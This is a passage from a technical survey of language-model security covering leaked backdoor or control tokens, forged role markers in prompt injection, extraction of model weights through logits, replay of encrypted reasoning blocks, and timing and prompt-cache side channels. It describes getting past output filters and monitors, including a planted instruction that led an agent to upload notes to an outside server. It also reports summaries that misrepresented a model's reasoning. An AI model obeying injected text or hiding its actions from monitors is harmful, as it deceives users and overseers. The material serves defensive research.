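An attacker can use a paraphrased safety rule, but a control token is a random string, so the attacker needs its exact characters unless near misses also work. Word-for-word leaks are therefore the main danger. Zheng and colleagues found few of them, but a single leak would expose every server, because every server uses the same token.

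The model can also leak a token it learned in training, even if the token isn't in the current prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini with a backdoor. The training examples that these outputs most often reproduced closely all contained the trigger. Such leaks can be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model with a different backdoor, and only one was related to that backdoor. A customer would also find this kind of search difficult, because the scanner based on Bullwinkel's work needs the model's files and does not work through an API, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). People who have the weights may not need the model to produce the trigger, since the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads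 it from the weights.

### A learned condition is not a credential

An API key and a magic token are both secret strings, but only the API key is a credential, which the server checks before the model runs. A magic token changes the probabilities of the model's next words because the model learned to respond to it in training. The model has no list of authorised people, so the token works the same way for the company's tester and for a stranger who found it in a leaked file. Everyone who uses a mode shares the same token, so the provider cannot tell from the token who leaked it, or withdraw it from one person alone.

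If a token leaks, the provider can retrain the model with a new string, but the model may still respond to the old one. Microsoft notes that, in earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. The cleaner fix is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the token training and train it with a new string. This is manageable for Si and colleagues, who trained on eight GPUs, but more expensive for a large commercial model.

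Alternatively, the server can delete the leaked string from everything users send. This is quick, works as long as the mediation assumption holds, and is a sensible precaution even before a leak. But a filter that looks for the exact string would miss a similar string that still worked on the model.

A provider can avoid many of these problems by checking identity outside the model. In *sudoLLM* (2025), the system authenticates each user and then rewrites every question so that its wording signals what that user may see. If an unauthorised user copies an authorised user's question, the system rewrites it again with the unauthorised signal. The method can be public without weakening the protection. A stolen password still defeats it, but the provider can cancel the password. In *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), either the service can supply the user's role to the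 model or the user can type a key into the prompt. The provider can check who is asking only if the service supplies the role.

Used this way, a magic token is a useful internal signal. The server decides who gets which mode, and the token passes that decision to the model. But the public service still runs on weights that contain the unfiltered mode. The provider could instead keep that mode in a separate model that only its testers can reach. *sudoLLM* correctly objects that two models cost more to train and store, but with separate models a leaked string would not give customers the unfiltered mode.

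### Switches that need no secret

Role markers also change how a model treats text, but they aren't secret, since developers of downloadable models publish them. The way the server converts text into tokens protects them. A genuine marker is a single reserved token, but if a user types the same characters, the server can split them into several ordinary tokens.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to treat forged role markers as ordinary text. In their scenario, an attacker controls something an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and hides an instruction there between forged markers. Each comparison kept the text the same and changed only how it was converted into tokens. Treating the markers as ordinary text splits them into more tokens, so the team added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the comparison version. In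 three of four model families, treating the markers as ordinary text lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points.

In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points. The model inferred from the text that it was looking at a role marker, and when the team suppressed its reasoning, the drop grew to 50 points. In three of the four families, an attacker could also search for ordinary tokens that the model represents in almost the same way as the reserved ones. Zhan and colleagues examined the usual software option for splitting markers in the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, which share 67 tokenizer configurations. In 33 of those configurations, the option did not cover the markers around tool output, where much untrusted text arrives.

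A provider could build control tokens the same way, giving each mode a reserved number that the server never produces from a user's text. An attacker who knew the number would still have no direct way to send it. This would fit Kerckhoffs's principle much better than a secret string, although lookalike tokens would remain a risk.

Role markers only show the model who wrote a message, so their effect depends on how the model learned to rank messages in training. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) extends this ranking by placing earlier conversation below the user's message and tool output below that. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that writing the ranking into the prompt does little good. Training helps more, and *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) cites work by Guo and colleagues in which it raised GPT-5-Mini's average on 16 robustness tests from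 84.1% to 94.1%. Even so, an attacker who can try many times may need only one of the remaining failures. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) also tested 37 model variants and found that those that reliably put the system prompt above the user did not necessarily resist instructions hidden in a tool's output.

Providers can also write the safety policy in ordinary language. *Beyond Static Alignment* (2026) describes models that follow safety rules supplied with the request, so a company can change them without retraining. There is no secret string to steal, but anyone who can write the system prompt can change the policy.

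Si and colleagues withheld the version of their model with an unfiltered mode because of the risk of misuse. According to their project page, *LLMs Safety Control*, the public version has no magic tokens, and a few plain words in the system prompt select a constructive, refusing or general mode. Even without the unfiltered mode, not every setting is safe. On six safety tests, the constructive mode gave safe answers 96.7% of the time on average, compared with 62.4% for the general mode and 70.8% for the original Qwen3-8B.

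## What the model's outputs reveal about its weights

A provider can keep a model's weights on its own server, but every logit is calculated from those weights and carries information about them. Two papers measured how much at about the same time: *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024). Both found that a customer with ordinary API access could learn a hosted model's hidden width, which providers usually keep confidential, and a good deal about its final layer. API-only access therefore failed to keep the width and a small share of the weights private.

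### Why the logits fit into a small space

Before a model scores the next token, it condenses everything it has read into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The length $d$ is the hidden width. The final layer is a matrix $W$, a grid of weights with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden vector. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

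$$z = Wh$$

Each logit is a weighted sum of the same $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. The vocabulary size $V$ is usually much larger than $d$. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A prompt that produces the hidden vector (1, 2) gets the logits (1, 2, 3, −1, 4). Another prompt, with the hidden vector (3, 1), gets (3, 1, 4, 2, 7). A third, with (2, −1), gets (2, −1, 1, 3, 3), which is the second list minus the first. Every later list will also be a weighted sum of the first two, so this model's outputs all lie on one plane in the five-dimensional space of possible logits.

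An outsider can tell from the lists alone, without knowing $W$ or any hidden vector, that the third list is a combination of the first two. The rank of a collection of lists is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden width. An outsider can find the width of a real model by collecting outputs until the rank stops growing.

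The rank of a model's outputs shows how much of its width the model uses. Carlini and colleagues measured a rank of 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Computers round their results, so real outputs are never exact combinations of each other. The team therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, a downloadable model with a width of 2,048, the variation dropped sharply after the 2,047th direction.

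APIs return logprobs instead of logits, but this hides very little. A logprob is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the list, so subtracting the list's average logprob from each one removes the constant.

The bigger obstacle was that APIs reported logprobs for only the few most likely tokens. Some APIs also offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit so that developers can encourage or block certain words. A customer could use it to raise an unlikely token into the visible few, read its logprob, and correct for the known bias. Repeating this for each token exposed the whole list, although each feature was fairly harmless alone.

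### One layer for under $20

Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths they recovered were correct, but asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. The team did not extract the final layers of the newer models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
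|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper's headline estimate of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 therefore applies to the cheaper of two versions. The recovered layers were very close to the real ones. On LLaMA 7B, whose real weights are available for comparison, the typical error per weight was 0.00008, compared with 0.02 for random weights.

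These errors are "up to symmetries", which means that the team first lined up the recovered matrix with the real one. Some lining up is unavoidable, because different matrices can give identical outputs. In the toy model, one could halve the first column of $W$ and double the first number in every hidden vector, and no logit would change. More generally, for any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$,

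$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the attack recovers $WG$ for some unknown $G$. For a model the size of LLaMA 7B, $G$ contains about 17 million numbers and $W$ about 131 million. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could in principle remove about half of this uncertainty, but they had no efficient way to do it. They also suggest that rounding might help an attacker. If the provider stores each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, just one of the infinitely many candidate matrices should fall on the allowed values. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

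The final layer is also a small part of the model. Its 131 million weights are about 1.9% of LLaMA 7B, and the share falls to 0.4% in LLaMA 65B, which has the same vocabulary and a width of 8,192. Someone who has only the final layer cannot run the model, because the other layers produce the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, but they considered the result important because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about a deployed model of this kind.

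### Noticing when a model changes

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could do with the leak. They call the set of all outputs a model can produce its image, which in the toy model is the plane. Two models with different final layers almost always have different images, so the image works as a signature. The team compared an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M with the images of several checkpoints and similar models. The output matched only the image of the checkpoint that produced it.

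A customer can therefore collect outputs at two times and compare them. If the logits have changed but the image hasn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned part of the model without touching the final layer. If the image has changed completely, the provider has fine-tuned the whole model or replaced it. The team also expects that LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute and adds a small correction to the weights, would leave a recognisable trace, but had no efficient way to detect one.

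Unlike the API-TAIL audit, this test doesn't require the advertised model's weights. But a customer can use it only to learn that the model differs from last month's or matches one available elsewhere. It can't show that last month's model was the advertised one. A company that secretly resells a public model could also fine-tune it slightly to escape detection.

Finlayson and colleagues also estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650 but guessed 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the measurement up. Since most known models of that width have around 7 billion weights, they inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number of weights for each token. OpenAI confirmed the exact width to the other team, but it is still unpublished, so outsiders can't check the guess.

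"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" argues that these leaks help customers more than they harm providers. Customers can hold a company to account for unannounced changes, and auditors can check a model's identity without receiving its weights. Competitors gain little, because knowing a model's width doesn't improve their own models and they still can't recover the exact final layer. Knowing the model's image, the set of outputs it can produce, does make it cheaper to collect full lists of probabilities, which help people imitate the model or reconstruct its hidden prompt. The paper treats these as known threats that its methods only make more efficient.

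The argument is convincing about the weights but weaker about hidden prompts. The team estimates that getting a full list of next-token probabilities from a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes about 25,000 API calls without the image and about 800 with it. The same paper notes that OpenAI seemed to rely on the high cost of such queries for protection, and a thirtyfold saving undermines that protection. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes an attack that uses such probabilities to recover hidden prompts.

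### What providers took away

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before they published, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the specific queries the attack used. Access to token probabilities has also narrowed since then. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists the access the main American providers offered up to March 2026.

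| Model | Date | Most token probabilities available per position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 20 |
| o1 | December 2024 | None |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | None |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5, in some configurations |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5, in some configurations |
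| All Claude models | – | None |

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) presume that providers did this for security, though the providers may also have had other reasons. Other APIs still return token probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek's API as returning up to 20, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned between 5 and 20.

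Hiding the probabilities does not stop the attack if customers can still set a logit bias. A customer can vary the bias until the model outputs a different token, and so work out the logits from text alone. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this costs about ten times as much as the attack that uses probabilities.

Hiding token probabilities deprives honest users of a useful measurement. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) tests models by the surprisal they assign to different statements, which takes one pass per statement. Without probabilities, a researcher has to ask the model directly or sample many answers and count them. Customers also lose a cheap way to notice unannounced updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes watching the probabilities of a single output token on a short, fixed prompt, since most updates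 affect all the weights and should shift those probabilities.

Shortening the list also subtly biases estimates of a model's uncertainty. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) measures this uncertainty by entropy, the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might choose. With only 20 probabilities available, it has to treat all the remaining tokens as a single option, which makes its estimates slightly too low. If 10% of the probability were spread evenly over 1,000 unseen tokens, the error would be $0.1 \times \ln 1000$, or about 0.69.

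For some purposes, a model's stated confidence is a good substitute for its token probabilities. Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers, and token probabilities used to give finer scores than asking the grader how confident it was. Hsiao found that this had reversed in the GPT-5 generation. With carefully designed prompts, confidence stated in words held up better on subjective tasks than scores based on probabilities. The comparison covers only GPT models, because neither Claude nor the newest Gemini returned token probabilities.

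Removing logit bias would block the known attacks much more thoroughly, but developers use it to block unwanted words, force an answer into a particular format, or imitate the effect of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest a compromise that forbids using logit bias and probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack more expensive but keeps both features. Adding enough random noise to the logits would also hinder the attack, but it would make the model less useful. Because an attacker can open several accounts, limiting biased queries per prompt would require the provider to pool records from all its users, which creates a privacy risk.

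A provider can hide a model's width by adding false dimensions to its final layer, with weights too small to noticeably affect its answers. In one demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768. However, customers who audit the model using its image (the space of outputs it can produce) would then be measuring partly invented structure.

### Signatures that are hard to forge

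Outputs that lie in a model's image are easy to forge. In the toy model, adding two genuine lists of logits gives a new list on the same plane, even if the model never produced it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a stricter test. Nearly all current models scale the hidden vector to a standard length before the final layer. In the toy model, this would put every hidden vector on a circle, and multiplying by $W$ would stretch and tilt the circle into an ellipse. A genuine output would have to lie on that ellipse, not just on the plane.

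In wider models, the ellipse becomes a curved surface in many dimensions. Someone who knows the final layer can check an output by reversing the layer's effect and seeing whether the result has the right length. The team tried this on outputs from four downloadable models, after adjusting the outputs so that they also fitted the other models' images. The model that had produced an output always matched it best, by several orders of magnitude.

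Someone without the weights would first have to find the ellipse, which takes about $d(d+3)/2$ outputs. That is 5 outputs for the toy model and about 8.4 million for a model of width 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Fitting an ellipse to the outputs is also slow, because with known methods, doubling the width multiplies the computing time by about 64. The team estimated that the fitting would take thousands of years for the largest model, but this figure is rough because they extrapolated it from tests on widths of at most 256.

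A company could share its model's ellipse with a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes about whether the model had produced a harmful answer. However, a forger could still join genuine outputs from different conversations into a sentence the model never wrote. The scheme also depends on saved probabilities, which most providers no longer supply.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that a model can be identified using only the order of its tokens from most to least likely. For example, five tokens can be arranged in 120 orders, but a final layer with two columns can produce at most 20 of them. Larger models can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, so a full ranking almost certainly identifies the model. The method can also detect very small changes to the weights. After one training step changed Pythia 70M's weights by at most 0.00012, the updated model could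 not have produced any of the rankings tested from the old one.

The team proved that building a final layer to match a given set of rankings is at least NP-hard. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and nobody knows how hard a typical case is. In a small trial with a 128 × 64 matrix, attempts to match more than 50 rankings generally failed. When an attempt to match fewer rankings succeeded, the forged matrix could not produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the real one.

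If someone posts files supposedly stolen from a private model, a few rankings from its API can show whether the files are genuine, as long as the provider hasn't updated the model's final layer since the suspected theft.

Rankings also leak information. Over many prompts, they show which tokens tend to rise and fall together, and the team used this to approximately reconstruct the final layer of Pythia 70M. The reconstruction was much too rough to forge the signature, but it weakens one of the earlier repairs, Carlini and colleagues' suggestion to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. Banning the top token reveals the runner-up, so a customer who can keep extending the list can recover the ranking.

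A provider can limit what outputs reveal about the weights by showing only the top-ranked tokens. For Pythia 70M, showing between about 370 and 16,000 tokens let customers identify the model but not reconstruct its final layer well. Distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from a further-trained version of itself took 2,481 tokens. A commercial API that shows 5 or 20 tokens is well below these thresholds, so it reveals less about the weights, but customers also can't use the ranking to identify the model.

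### Structure across whole sequences

The low-rank argument so far concerns only the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found a looser pattern over longer stretches of text. They built a large table with a row for each opening passage and columns for possible continuations, and filled it with the logits a model gave to the tokens after each combination. In a wide range of downloadable models, a table of much lower rank approximated the original well. The final layer alone doesn't explain this, and an untrained model didn't show the same pattern.

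A model's outputs on one prompt are roughly a weighted combination of its outputs on others. Researchers used this to continue a passage by combining the logits for unrelated prompts, including scrambled nonsense. The continuations clearly reflected the passage and matched the model's own behaviour better than an earlier version of the model did. The researchers suggest that an attacker might use this method to get a forbidden answer without the input filter seeing the forbidden prompt. But to find the coefficients for the combination, they had to query the model with the real passage, which a filter would have seen. They expect that a weaker model could supply the coefficients instead, but did not test this. The method also needs full logits, so it is more a reason for caution about logit access than a working way around a provider's filters.

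Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, then proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a close copy of any model with this structure from logit queries. The copy reproduces the probabilities of whole texts without recovering the original weights. The proof assumes that the approximation error shrinks in proportion to $1/r^{C}$ as the rank $r$ grows, for some large $C$. In the real model they measured, the exponent was only about 0.1, so halving the error would take roughly a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn from a model with 8 million weights trained on children's stories, and it wrote readable but imperfect sentences.

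### Recovering all the weights

Nobody has published a way to recover all the weights of a large production model through its API. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before the final one. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so its effect is easy to separate out, but the earlier layers also apply nonlinear functions, normalise their results and pass information between tokens.

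Researchers have recovered complete networks of simpler kinds. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) describes earlier attacks that relied on finding the exact inputs at which a single unit switches on or off, including one that recovered a network with 1.2 million weights. These attacks require changing the input by tiny amounts, but a language model's API accepts only whole tokens. It also returns rounded results, and the model behind it is thousands of times larger.

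Research on recovering the parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, progressed quickly in 2026. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studied attention, the component that passes information between tokens, in a simplified setting that the paper says has no immediate implications. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) recovered structure from the feed-forward network, the other main component, when an attacker could query it in isolation. On December 3, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) reported recovering a complete block containing both components in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*.

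The largest reconstructed block had about 1.05 million weights, and the attack needed less than half a query per weight. The reconstructed blocks matched the originals to within 0.8%, even in the least precise 16-bit format tested. As in the attack on the final layer, each reconstructed block is equivalent in effect to the original, but its individual weights may differ.

The attacker in these experiments has much more access than an API customer. Zheng and colleagues built the blocks themselves and assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could feed in arbitrary lists of numbers, and could read the block's output directly. An API customer sends tokens through dozens of blocks in a row and sees only text, perhaps with a few probabilities. The blocks were also small; LLaMA 7B has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as the largest one. Zheng and colleagues cite one attack developed around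 the same time that handled several layers, but it worked on small artificial models with very high-precision arithmetic and gave the attacker more of the model's internal results.

Exact extraction is also more than many attackers need. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes it from functional imitation, in which an attacker trains a cheaper model on the API's answers without needing the original weights.

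## Hidden reasoning, stored state and timing

An imitator learns more from a model's reasoning than from its final answers, because the reasoning shows how the model reached them. This is one reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not return it in readable form. But their customers held complete encrypted copies of it, and until the summer of 2026 a customer could get the providers' models to reveal what those copies contained. The attack did not require the weights or a way to break the encryption.

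### Why hidden reasoning leaves the server

Safety is another reason to hide the reasoning, since developers do not hold it to the same standards as the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difference to the risk that a model penalised for harmful reasoning would learn to disguise it, making the reasoning less useful for monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers pay for the reasoning tokens and can see how many there were, but can read at most a summary.

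Hiding the reasoning is awkward because API servers often keep nothing between requests. To ask a second question, the customer's program resends the whole conversation with the new question at the end. If the reasoning were missing, the model would lose access to it, perhaps halfway through a task in which it had asked the program to look something up. The provider could store the reasoning itself, and OpenAI offers this, but storage costs money and some customers have arrangements that prevent OpenAI from keeping their data.

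Providers therefore encrypt the reasoning and send it to the customer, whose program returns it with the next request. Anthropic describes this part of the response as an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, to be passed back unchanged. For Gemini 3 models, Google's *Thought signatures* requires the developer's program to return it when the model calls one of the program's functions, and the server rejects requests that omit it.

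The providers had not published the details of their encryption by July 2026, but the blocks behave as if they were produced by authenticated encryption. This method scrambles text with a secret key and attaches a tag, a short code calculated from the key and the scrambled text. If anyone changes a character, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block. Customers therefore cannot read or rewrite the reasoning.

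### Genuine blocks in the wrong place

In May, the cryptographer Matthew Green reported in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected every altered encrypted reasoning block but accepted unaltered ones out of order, in other conversations and in other accounts. In one test, GPT-5.5 wrote out a social security number that it could only have read in a block from a different account. Green concluded that each provider probably used one key for all its customers. The provider could use a block's tag to verify that it had made the block, but not which customer or conversation it had made the block for.

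In some cases, OpenAI did check which organisation encrypted reasoning came from. In February, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) reported in *Incident Report* that software that spreads requests over several OpenAI accounts had failed because OpenAI rejected encrypted reasoning from another organisation. A user who switched accounts mid-conversation reported the same error in *Codex App*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Green's result suggests that by May the check did not cover every route, or that OpenAI had removed it.

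Green could not exploit the flaw to much effect. A model told to keep something secret mostly did so, even after Green moved its reasoning to a new conversation. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the reported flaw, and Anthropic saw no security implications. Green still thought that reasoning important enough to encrypt should be tied to one account and one conversation, and published the results partly so that others could try to exploit the flaw.

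Panfilov and colleagues published a working attack for extracting hidden reasoning in August. They found that most models from the same provider could read each other's reasoning. Every Gemini model they tested accepted reasoning from every other, and the GPT-5.6 models accepted it from all earlier generations tested. Among the Claude models, only Fable 5 produced reasoning that the others could not read. An attacker could therefore get a cheaper, less guarded model to reveal a well-guarded model's reasoning, without attacking the well-guarded model directly.

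Because the team could not compare the recovered text with the original, it compared the recovered text's length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider reported. On 120 programming problems, the two were usually close. This makes large omissions unlikely, but a text of the right length can still contain wrong words.

### What the blocks contained

Developers often publish complete records of an AI agent's work so that others can study or repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 encrypted blocks. A language model then searched this reasoning for private information and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys.

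Only 1,028 of the blocks (0.3%) contained anything private, but they were spread over 328 records (4.9% of the total). Some of the personal data belonged to people invented for benchmarks, but records from genuine users yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys.

Most of this information was already public. By the paper's broadest count, the genuine records yielded 704 private items, 640 of which also appeared in the visible conversation. The other 64, about 9%, could be read only because of the encryption flaw. They may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations or from text that users had deleted before publishing.

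When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a conversation or codebase, the agent sometimes listed the passwords and keys it needed to remove in its reasoning. The visible text no longer contained them, but the list remained in an encrypted block that the user could not check.

The flaw also undermined output filters, because they check the answer that the user sees. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned about how thieves steal particular car models, then gave harmless advice to manufacturers. The recovered reasoning contained the details about theft that the answer had left out. The team presents this only as a proof of concept, but the same gap would matter more for the weapons questions that Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block.

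An attacker could also use the flaw to put text into someone else's conversation. Panfilov and colleagues planted an instruction in an encrypted block near the end of a long research record. When they resumed the work from that record, as a victim might, Claude Opus 4.7 treated the instruction as its own earlier reasoning and uploaded its notes to an outside server after every change. Neither the victim nor a monitor that reads the visible conversation would have seen the instruction.

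Encryption hides a block from anyone without the key, but the provider's server has the key and decrypts any submitted block it accepts. An attacker who can choose the account, conversation and model in which the server decrypts a block may not need the key. The rules for when the server decrypts, and for whom, are therefore part of the security boundary.

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

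One possible repair is to keep the reasoning on the server and give the customer only a random reference number. This leaves attackers nothing to replay, but the provider has to store everything again. Panfilov and colleagues also propose a way to keep the blocks with the customer. Each new block would carry a fingerprint of where it belongs:

$$a_{n+1} = H\big(u \,\|\, c \,\|\, H(r_n \,\|\, s_2) \,\|\, s_1\big)$$

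Here $u$ identifies the user and $c$ the conversation, $r_n$ is the reasoning in the previous block, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are extra values mixed into the calculation. The symbol $\|$ joins two pieces of data, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any data into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. The tag would cover this fingerprint. If someone moved the block to another account, $u$ would no longer match and the server would reject it.

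An attacker could still replay an entire conversation in its original order, so the scheme makes extraction more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It also doesn't protect blocks that people have already published. For those, a provider has to retire the old key, which prevents customers from resuming their old conversations.

Anthropic made a similar repair, called preserved thinking. Its help article *Preserved thinking* confirms that users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before it. The server now checks that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages have not changed since the model produced the reasoning. If they have, the server returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let it drop the reasoning and answer without it.

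For some models, the reasoning also works only in the account that produced it or in a linked account, such as one in the same parent organisation. The server drops reasoning from any other account without returning an error.

| Claude models | Accounts in which reasoning is tied to its conversation | Reasoning tied to the account that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
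| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those created since August 31, 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse by imitators there. But on four of these models, an imitator with an account created before August 31 can still edit the conversation around the reasoning.

Anthropic also limits which models can read each other's reasoning, according to its developer documentation. Reasoning can mostly pass from weaker models to stronger ones but not back. For example, Fable 5 can read Opus 5's reasoning, but Opus 5 cannot read Fable 5's. Older models, up to Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, can still read one another's. Panfilov and colleagues report that their attack stopped working after they informed the providers, so something other than these limits must be protecting the older models. Anthropic mentions improved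 classifiers that look for extraction attempts.

Honest developers lose some freedom to edit conversations. Many programs replace early messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long for the model, and others insert reminders or change the list of tools partway through. These edits change the text before a reasoning block, so they now cause an error or the loss of the reasoning. Anthropic recommends dropping the reasoning only as a stopgap and warns that doing so can greatly increase the number of tokens the model produces. It offers a summarising service and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, both still in beta.

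To remove a password from a conversation, a developer must also remove every reasoning block after its first appearance. Panfilov and colleagues advise anyone who publishes records in which an agent saw private information to simply delete all the encrypted reasoning.

On November 17, three months after the attack became public, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 handles earlier reasoning differently when a developer edits the beginning of a conversation. The change resembles Anthropic's repair, which suggests that OpenAI was fixing the same flaw, but the entry does not mention it. The main evidence that Google made a repair is that the researchers could no longer carry out their attack.

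Even with a perfect check of account, conversation and model, a user might still get the model to repeat its earlier reasoning, because the model has to read that reasoning to continue from it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best and advise against treating it as confidential storage.

The team also doubts that hiding the reasoning is always worthwhile. Customers who can read only a summary have to trust it, and some summaries were misleading. For one competition problem, the summary described Claude Opus 4.8 working through the geometry, but in the recovered reasoning the model began by recognising the problem and stating the answer. The team suggests that providers might eventually show the reasoning of older models, so that many more people could look for signs of bad behaviour. A provider could also delete the reasoning after each answer, as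 some already allow, but the model would then lose its working notes.

### What the length of the reasoning reveals

A customer who cannot read a block of hidden reasoning can still see how long it is. Green used this to recover a secret from an application's instructions, which told the model never to reveal it. If a model has to reason longer when one bit of the secret is 1 than when it is 0, the length of the block reveals the bit, even if the visible answer is always the same.

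Green tested this on a secret of eight bits, with ten trials for each bit, and found the same signal in the model's response time. Someone using an ordinary chat window could therefore measure it without access to the blocks. Green failed to extract the hidden instructions of a commercial model, and found that GPT and Claude would invent plausible ones when pressed.

Measuring a short secret could take far fewer requests than guessing it. At ten trials per bit, measuring one of Si and colleagues' 41-bit control tokens would take about 410 requests, while guessing it would take over a trillion. This assumes that the model can reason reliably about individual characters of the token, which nobody has tested, but the possibility is a good reason to keep valuable secrets out of the prompt.

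Better encryption would not help, because the signal comes from the amount of work the model does. The provider could stop the model from reasoning about secrets, but Green points out that deciding when to stop it often takes reasoning too. Making every reply take equally long would hide the signal, but customers would always wait as long as the slowest reply takes.

### Shared prompt caches

Response times can also reveal what other customers have written. Many requests to an application begin with the same long instructions. A server can keep its key-value cache for that opening and reuse it for later requests that start the same way, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If unrelated customers share this prompt cache, one customer can infer from a fast response that another has recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

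Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 API providers for prompt caching in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They measured the time to the first token for prompts that began the same way as an earlier prompt and for prompts that did not, then used a statistical test to compare the two sets of times. To find out whether customers shared a cache, they sent the earlier prompt from one account and took the measurements from another. They detected caching at eight providers and cache sharing between unrelated customers at seven, including OpenAI.

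Long, unpredictable prompts are fairly safe because an attacker learns only whether a guess was right. A standard form with one unknown field is more exposed, because the attacker can try each likely entry. The timings also suggested that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, processes each token using only the tokens before it. OpenAI had not made this design detail public.

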